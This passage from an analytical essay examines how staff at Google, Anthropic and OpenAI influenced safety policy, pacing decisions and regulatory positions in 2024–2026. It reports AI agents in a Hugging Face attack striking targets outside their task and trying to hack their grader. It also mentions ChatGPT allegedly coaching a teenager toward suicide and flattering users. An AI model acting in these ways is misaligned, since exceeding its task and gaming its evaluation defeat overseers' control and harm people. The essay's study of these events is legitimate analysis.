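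*Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, the engineer Marian Croak, in February 2021 to stabilise them. In 2022, Google moved another group, Responsible Innovation, which served as its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, into the global affairs division. Google said the move would make governance more centralised, but some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. By early 2024, the group had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it again.

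Later in 2024, Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said this would bring them closer to where the company builds its models. At the end of August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs in early September, further from model development.

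Global affairs also runs Google's lobbying and public policy. Members of the team told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

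Google's reason has some merit, since a central team can spot the same problem in several products, and senior policy staff may have more influence with executives than a research group does. But if being close to the models helped the teams in 2024, moving away loses that benefit. The new arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. The team studies the psychological effects of chatbots, and a bad result could embarrass colleagues who are trying to persuade lawmakers that Google's products are safe.

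The same team tests Google's models for dangers involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The move therefore affects work on both catastrophic risk and harm to users, and is hard to read as a victory for either. It also came during a wider loss of independence at DeepMind. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab would have no new chief executive after Demis Hassabis gave up the post. Google may not have specifically wanted to weaken the responsibility team. The team's members could show whether the move mattered by recording how early they see each new model and how often they get a release changed, and comparing both with their time in DeepMind.

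### Product staff or colleagues worried about catastrophe

None of these accounts describes colleagues focused on catastrophic risk arguing against protection for users. Opponents' reasons were user metrics, revenue or adults' freedom to choose. However, colleagues focused on catastrophic risk can influence a decision they take no part in if they have already decided which tests the company builds. When OpenAI released HH, it had a formal process for checking whether a new model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons but no release test for flattery, which is the kind of gap ideological capture would produce.

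Concern about human extinction doesn't always lead a company to neglect harm to users, and such neglect can have other causes. Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism than OpenAI does, yet it was testing for sycophancy, or flattery of users, three years before the GPT-4o update. Meta's rules permitted sensual conversations with children while Yann LeCun, a sceptic of extinction risk, was its chief AI scientist. Two companies are too few to establish whether concern about extinction generally makes neglect of users more likely.

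OpenAI looked for some present-day harms, such as fraud and child exploitation, which involve wrongdoers it can block without upsetting other customers. It was much slower to look for harm from a product that people enjoyed, as we would expect if commercial interests had shaped its tests. The testers' training may also have contributed, since people who test computer systems often learn to think about attackers.

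Product staff and safety colleagues could also both be responsible. Managers under commercial pressure might first decide how many people and chips safety teams get, and safety leaders might then assign most of them to catastrophic risk. Both decisions would leave less for a team working on harm to users, but only the first would look like a conflict with product staff.

OpenAI's records from before April 2025, when researchers were already working on tests for sycophancy, could help separate these explanations. If managers took people off that work to meet a launch date, that would suggest pressure from product staff. If safety leaders moved them to tests for biological weapons when there was no deadline, that would suggest the safety leaders' own priorities were responsible. In rushed releases, pressure from product staff alone should reduce every kind of test, while a preference for catastrophic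 risk should lead to cuts in tests for emotional reliance but not in those for weapons. Even then, a company might protect the weapons tests because governments ask about them, so an investigator would also need to know who had asked for each test.

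## Disputes at Anthropic, a company founded on safety concerns

Safety staff at OpenAI and Google often had to persuade managers who worried less than they did. People who feared catastrophic risk founded Anthropic and still run it, so employees who object there don't have to argue that the danger is real. But their colleagues may have concluded that Anthropic must keep competing because of that danger.

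### The promise to stop

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times.

In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish regular reports on risk. It also said it would delay development if its leaders judged both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would continue, which could make the world less safe.

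Under the old promise, if a researcher thought the safeguards were inadequate, managers had to show that the researcher was wrong or break the company's own rule. The new version also requires the researcher to convince executives that Anthropic is far enough ahead to accept a delay, and executives know much more about the company's competitive position than safety staff do.

The old promise had problems too. Nobody had a reliable way to tell whether safeguards were adequate for a very capable model, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so before the promise applies. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the public risk reports but worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The revision also helped the business by removing a rule that might have halted a profitable model.

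Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not just AI. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at the company and in himself. He did not name any decision he objected to, and he resigned about two weeks before Anthropic published the new policy. His departure is weak evidence of a dispute over the revision, though he may have known it was coming.

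### Bargaining with the Pentagon

Anthropic was also negotiating with the Pentagon that winter over military use of Claude. It wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while officials wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Axios reported at the time, citing one source, that Anthropic faced unease among its engineers about working with the Pentagon.

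That unease limited what Dario Amodei could offer. A concession that satisfied the Pentagon might have driven away researchers whom competitors would hire. But the unease may also have strengthened his position, because a negotiator whose staff would reject a deal has a believable reason to refuse it. The February letter from Google and OpenAI employees also made it harder for their companies to undercut Anthropic.

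Anthropic kept the limits. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides have been fighting over that label in court. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and outsiders can check that claim in this case. The dispute is also evidence that people who fear extinction care about other things, since domestic surveillance has little to do with extinction. It doesn't show that staff can overrule Anthropic's leaders, because staff and leaders largely agreed here.

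### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon said many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought private companies shouldn't make this gamble on their own, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

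He worried that pressure to race would eventually make Anthropic cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He didn't accuse the company of hiding an incident or breaking a rule, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also thought Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

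Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, although Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) states three years in its headline. He worked on making models more capable, not on a safety team. His account is therefore weak evidence of how managers treated their safety researchers' advice, but better evidence of how the people who build the models justify their work to themselves. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so the ban he proposed could have cost him money.

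Coxon's colleagues' replies are stronger evidence than his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

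The 10% estimate is Hubinger's own, although a summary published by The Korea Times attributed it to Anthropic. It is alarming by the standards of people who study the subject. The median worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment ended at 20%, but that figure covered the whole period to 2100. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is better evidence than his estimate, because he was describing his own field at his own company and had an incentive to make it sound good. He evidently didn't expect to lose his job for saying it.

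Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. Paddo points out that this is how an ordinary press embargo works. Advance planning can't explain why people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him.

Amodei also agreed, telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," paddo reports. The day before, he had published an essay explaining why AI companies should slow down. Paddo thinks Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, since Coxon's main objection was to a private company making the decision and Amodei's plan left Anthropic in charge of its own pace. Coxon wasn't satisfied either. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon was still making his case at Stanford in November.

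### Amodei's case for slowing down but not stopping

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress had sped up drastically. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

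He proposed that each company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

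The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains why Anthropic won't stop. Amodei starts from the idea that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. If several companies can build it, a careful one can publish its methods, attract the best staff and push the others to copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

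Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The argument also gives little guidance on when to stop. Suppose Anthropic's leaders thought their own models carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and a competitor's carried 20%. They would conclude that they should stay ahead. If new evidence raised those figures to 30% and 40%, they would reach the same conclusion, although the danger from their own work had tripled.

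OpenAI's leaders can reason the same way about Anthropic. If each company believes the other is more dangerous, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. This belief is hard to correct because staff at either company could check their own safeguards in detail but would know much less about their competitor's. That makes Coxon's remark about paranoia a more serious criticism than it sounds.

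Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince it, and the February revision removed the rule that came closest to specifying this. But he also asks for laws that would bind Anthropic, including mandatory testing and government power to block a model. Someone who merely wanted an excuse to race wouldn't need to ask for such laws, though strict laws can also favour a company that already meets them.

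### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

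Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever improvements researchers have found in the meantime.

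The waiting period has a larger effect, provided Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long it would delay superintelligence. The table combines its figures with Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
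|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Amodei had hoped for a year or two. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year, and a 60-day wait would gain about a third. Both estimates come from one model of an event that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. But the model would have to underestimate the gain by a factor of about ten for the 14-day wait to gain even one year.

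In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car. Lifland and his colleagues also want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China. They think learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

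The delay could still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to protect one model, and Lifland's estimate doesn't measure that. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, the delay will have done a great deal of good even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Postponing a training run also gives a company practice at slowing down, which is partly why Lifland values the 14-day wait. Managers find out which contracts and schedules get in the way, and staff learn that the company can change a date for safety. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which may matter more than the delay.

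It is less clear than Amodei suggests how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Six weeks is about half the lead of a company that is three months ahead, but research continued, so Anthropic probably lost less than that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have been pleased by something else in the announcement, or they may have thought that a safer model would sell better. Either way, the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon.

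### Whether shared beliefs restrain the company

If shared beliefs mean that objections are heard, Anthropic should change its decisions after its staff object, and the events of 2026 fit that prediction. In July, hundreds of employees and some of the company's leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work around the start of September, a week before Coxon resigned, and Fortune (2026) reports that its announcement mentioned the signatures. Amodei announced the delay six days after Axios published its article on worried insiders.

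But Anthropic had made that decision before the article appeared, and staff and executives had been watching the same events. Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down were faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and either could have persuaded him even if no employee had objected. Showing that objections led to the delay would require knowing who first proposed it and how long a delay they wanted. Getting six weeks would suggest that safety staff had more influence if they had asked for six weeks than if they had asked for six months.

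If the second reading is right and shared beliefs supply a common justification for racing, leaders will accept an objector's account of the danger but reject any remedy that would make Anthropic lose its place at the front. This is almost exactly what happened to Coxon. The February revision also fits this reading, as does the choice of 14 days. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right if the law required every company to wait, but Anthropic will wait only 14 on its own. His reason is consistent, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, but it would also justify waiting seven days or not at all.

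Objections at Anthropic therefore seem to have more influence over how the company competes at the frontier of AI than over whether it does. A researcher who wants better security before the next training run can appeal to what everyone there believes, and may win a six-week delay. Arguing that Anthropic should stop building frontier models means challenging the belief that the company must stay in the race, which brought most of the staff there. People who reject that belief have little reason to join or stay, so dissent can fade without anyone punishing it. This would be an unusual kind of ideological capture, because the belief that staff find hard to question also suits a company that sells AI models.

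That overlap makes it hard to tell conviction from commercial interest at Anthropic, but January may bring a clearer test. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to meet a higher standard of alignment and security. If the new model's safeguards fall short of that standard just as OpenAI or Google releases a better model, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay and lowering the standard.

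## Researchers and policy staff: who sets a company's position on regulation

Employees may be able to influence their company's position on regulation even when they can't change what it builds. At OpenAI, the global affairs team under Chris Lehane presents the company's position on laws. In April 2026 the company backed a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but by September it was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Some OpenAI researchers say they helped cause the change. If they did, that is better evidence that staff can influence the company's direction than anything in the disputes over releases and computing power.

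### California's bills of 2024 and 2025

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI companies to test their models thoroughly for the ability to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the issue and raised concerns about national security. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. In his reply, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, he also noted that OpenAI had already committed repeatedly to performing these tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after strong opposition from technology companies.

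A company that means to keep its promise may still object to such a law, because it can revise a promise when circumstances change, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to stop training.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. Anthropic backed it late in the legislative session, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI's position is less clear. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the bill. But *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed it, and a year later Lehane listed it among the laws OpenAI had supported. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI pressed for changes in private and accepted the result. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) recommended that California avoid duplicating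 the safety rules of other democratic governments, such as the European Union's code of practice.

OpenAI was friendlier that year to plans for stopping state laws altogether. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Lehane wrote a long LinkedIn post strongly suggesting the company favoured a federal moratorium on state laws. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025).

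### Two sides in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited AI companies' liability for catastrophes. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Fortune (2026) noted that SB 3444 had nothing on children's safety.

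Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that some OpenAI employees expressed disappointment about the company's support for the liability bill, and that within weeks OpenAI had dropped it and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. That bill resembled the laws in California and New York but added yearly outside audits. The Illinois House passed it on 27 May (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*), and the governor signed it on 6 July.

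The order of events fits the employees' account, but OpenAI had other reasons to switch. Experts had told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so the company probably lost little by dropping it. SB 315 also suited its policy staff's strategy, which Lehane called "reverse federalism". Under this plan, large states pass matching laws that create a national standard in practice, which Congress can later adopt. A company that sells the same model in every state can also follow three similar laws much more easily than three different ones.

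Staff pressure could still have decided the timing. A policy team that already wanted matching state laws might have waited for a milder bill if its colleagues hadn't been complaining about the current one.

### Brockman's second donation

The employees also complained about Leading the Future. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give the same amount in 2026. Brockman said he was acting in a personal capacity. Some employees still saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

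At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, based on internal Slack messages, that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a blog post on the subject for staff on 1 June. The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that no outside political group spoke for the company, that OpenAI had never donated to a super PAC, and that it didn't direct Leading the Future's activities.

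Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time".

This is the strongest evidence that employees changed anything, because Brockman cited their discomfort. He was writing to those employees, so he had reason to stress their feelings over any other motive. But he never announced the decision publicly, and outsiders first learned of it from The New York Times on 30 September. If he had wanted to win over voters or legislators, he would have had little reason to keep quiet for more than three months.

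Brockman may already have been hesitating when employees confronted Lehane in May. Leading the Future had said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March, and it still hadn't. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Earlier complaints from staff could have caused his hesitation, or he could have had doubts of his own.

In July, WIRED reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) describes the donors as researchers who study AI's risks. They gave an average of about $31,000 each, a large sum even for well-paid people, but Brockman's first donation was more than 100 times their total. Guardrails Alliance has credited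 pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal. However, it has an obvious interest in that explanation, and news of the seven donations came out a month after he had told staff about the reversal.

Employees didn't get a full account of the company's ties to Leading the Future. According to Transformer, the June post left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated organisation Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future and OpenAI denied that OpenAI had given money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. OpenAI said the Brockmans hadn't donated to Build American AI either, but Leamer said Leading the Future funds it, so their money could have reached it indirectly.

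Even so, Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show the post to congressional staff. Researchers at OpenAI were evidently talking to lawmakers themselves, and wanted to be able to say that the super PAC didn't speak for their employer.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's support for state laws still had limits in July. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) welcomed the three state laws but warned other states against "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules. He wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

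Six days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On 21 August, two weeks after its warning about Astra, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing and to strengthen security throughout development.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between these views. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often couldn't.

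The moat argument is weaker for SB 53 because the law's main duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A two-year-old startup would be exempt from them unless California lowered the threshold, so the proposal would mostly affect OpenAI's large rivals, which can also afford to comply. OpenAI might still have gained an advantage by asking for safeguards it had just installed at "great cost", since its rivals would then have to pay for them too.

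On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills and called for mandatory national regulation. One of the four, SB 813, lets California designate independent organisations that assess AI risks, and another sets standards for AI auditors. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". He still preferred federal assessments, but no longer wanted California to wait for them.

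The endorsement came after the legislature had passed SB 813, so it couldn't have helped the bill pass. Newsom signed both auditing bills the same day, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI's call for federal rules is more informative, because Congress hadn't passed any and the company could have kept relying on voluntary commitments. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and a company that welcomed regulation might have seemed more reassuring to investors who had read about Hugging Face.

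### Which explanation fits the timing

Researchers and other employees told Curi, for the Axios report of 2 October, that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. In the same report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Sources close to the AI companies said executives had noticed the political backlash to AI and concluded that some regulation was coming, so they tried to shape it in their favour.

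The table compares what came shortly before each change.

| OpenAI's move in 2026 | Staff pressure | Safety incidents and warnings | State of the legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops SB 3444 and endorses SB 315, spring | Complaints about SB 3444 | Hugging Face attack still two months away from disclosure | SB 3444 unlikely to pass; SB 315 passes the House on 27 May |
| Brockman tells staff he plans no second donation, June | Complaints about the super PAC; tense meeting in May | Attack not yet disclosed | No bill at stake |
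| Asks California to toughen SB 53, 21 August | Petition on the pace of AI, 28 July | Attack disclosed on 21 July; Astra warning on 7 August | SB 53 already law |
| Endorses four California bills and asks for national rules, 9 September | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 8 September | Astra's Critical rating confirmed on 1 September | State bills already through the legislature; no federal law |

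The Hugging Face attack and Astra can't explain the first two changes, which came before either was public. OpenAI's own explanation is also weak for those changes. Its models were improving all year, which doesn't explain why it supported a liability shield in April and a bill requiring audits a few weeks later. Staff pressure best explains Brockman's decision, and in Illinois staff pressure and the poor prospects of SB 3444 probably both contributed.

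In mid-July Lehane was warning states not to regulate too much, but five weeks later, in August, OpenAI asked one of them for more rules on monitoring models before release and securing the systems that run them. Those were the things that had gone wrong at Hugging Face, and without that attack OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for those particular rules. Staff may have used the attack to win an argument they had been losing, but they hadn't suddenly become influential in those five weeks.

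OpenAI's endorsements of four state bills in September fit better with the company expecting regulation. A company gives up very little by supporting a bill that has already passed, and it can earn some goodwill with the people who will write the next one. Coxon's resignation the day before probably didn't prompt the endorsements, since he worked for a competitor and OpenAI would have needed more than a day to settle its position on four bills.

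Public opinion is the hardest explanation to test. Many Americans were already worried about AI, which helps explain why OpenAI moved towards regulation rather than away from it. But attitudes like that build up over months, so they don't explain why it moved in a particular week.

This kind of comparison is also biased toward staff pressure as an explanation, because employees had been complaining since at least the spring, so everything OpenAI did from then on followed a complaint. Better evidence would be drafts of the company's positions from before and after the May meeting, and a list of what employees asked for and didn't get.

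### Why researchers have leverage

A company can usually replace a policy employee who disagrees with its position on a bill, but a leading AI researcher is much harder to replace because few people can do the work and competitors want to hire them. The largest pay offers to such researchers were many times the size of Brockman's planned donation, so losing even one of them over the super PAC would have been expensive compared with the donation itself. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

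A researcher's threat to leave is also more believable when they have somewhere better to go. An OpenAI researcher who wants stricter laws can move to Anthropic, which has generally supported them earlier than OpenAI has. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned with Anthropic's side. Anthropic researchers who think their own company's position is too weak have less leverage, because no larger competitor takes a stricter one.

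Companies have strengthened researchers' leverage by letting them criticise strategy on X and by giving them their shares sooner, which leaves them with less to lose by quitting. Staff also know that mass resignation threats can work, since such threats brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

However, the people with the most leverage may not be the ones who care most about regulation. The highest pay has gone to researchers who can make models more capable, while Fearn describes the donors to Guardrails Alliance as people who study AI's risks. OpenAI evidently thought it could do without the three safety researchers it fired in October, whatever its reasons for firing them. Safety staff probably have the most influence when the researchers who train the models agree with them, and the July petition suggests that many do.

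This leverage can also serve aims other than safety. If elite researchers came to believe that regulation was stifling their work, their scarcity would let them push their employers to oppose it.

### The complaint from Washington

A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI was no longer acting as a leader on policy, and that its researchers had "neutered" the company. Officials had also complained that AI companies in general opposed proposals at one point and supported them at another. This makes it harder to negotiate with OpenAI, because an agreement with its executives may not last if its researchers reject it.

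But "neutered" is an odd description of a company that had just endorsed five state bills and called for a national law. It makes more sense if the source wanted OpenAI to help the administration resist regulation. The comment also came weeks after officials began attacking effective altruism, when it was convenient to blame researchers for a company's politics. A White House official contradicted the source, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing the voluntary accord it had signed with the president on 29 September. The accord suggests that OpenAI's executives could still make a deal with the administration.

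The researchers' reported complaints concerned the super PAC and liability for catastrophes, not Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or flattering users excessively. Forlini reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's authors in sometimes heated negotiations. OpenAI supported the result. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

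Policy staff, legislators and a family's tragedy seem to have influenced Adam's Law more than pressure from researchers did. This is roughly what we would expect under ideological capture, where researchers use their influence on catastrophic risk and leave others to deal with harm to users. It's also possible that researchers supported the law from the start and didn't need to fight their own company over it, so there was no dispute for reporters to cover.

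## Which risks get release thresholds, staff and computing power

Safety staff at an AI company may worry about dozens of dangers, but only a few have a release threshold, a level of measured danger at which the company's safety framework requires safeguards or a halt. Researchers who test for these dangers can cite a written rule to justify delaying a release, while colleagues who study other harms have to persuade someone without one. The companies publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare which risks have thresholds without relying on former employees' memories.

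### Dangers with a threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI published a document setting thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2026, it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The table below compares these two documents with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

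Elon Musk's company xAI used to sort dangers into malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). Its newer framework follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice (xAI, 2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the code always requires companies to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company can name a risk without setting a threshold for it, so for xAI the table shows only whether a danger is one of those four.

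| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | On the EU list |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold, including mass scams | On the EU list |
| Loss of control | Exploratory levels in its legal framework | Threshold | Threshold for stealth | Threshold | On the EU list |
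| AI self-improvement | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Part of loss of control | Not on the EU list |
| Manipulation | Named as a risk, no threshold | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | No threshold | On the EU list |
| Emotional reliance, bias and similar harms | Standard testing and research | Usage policy and research on societal impacts | Other responsibility practices | Separate safety processes | Not on the EU list |

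Of the five companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism and the most extreme list of risks. It defines catastrophic risk as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and another covers AI systems that could commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe more likely. Its table has no row for cyberattacks, although separate Anthropic documents cover other harms and legal definitions of catastrophe.

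Meta's list comes closest to covering everyday harm. Its cyber section includes "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends someone, often for months, before taking their savings. Meta would treat a model as dangerous if it made such scams so much cheaper that they caused mass casualties or significant financial losses. Scammers look for victims on Facebook and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, so the company has had many chances to learn about this danger.

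None of the four companies with thresholds in the table has one for discrimination. Silva and Oduro point out that two other companies have gone further. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and the Canadian developer Cohere covers harm from "ordinary, non-malicious use". The larger companies' frameworks leave a gap here because they mostly concern malicious users or models that disobey, and a chatbot that makes a lonely person dependent on it may be working as its designers intended. Strauss and colleagues similarly complain that AI companies' disclosures concentrate on malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that could do as much harm.

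### OpenAI drops persuasion from its tracked dangers

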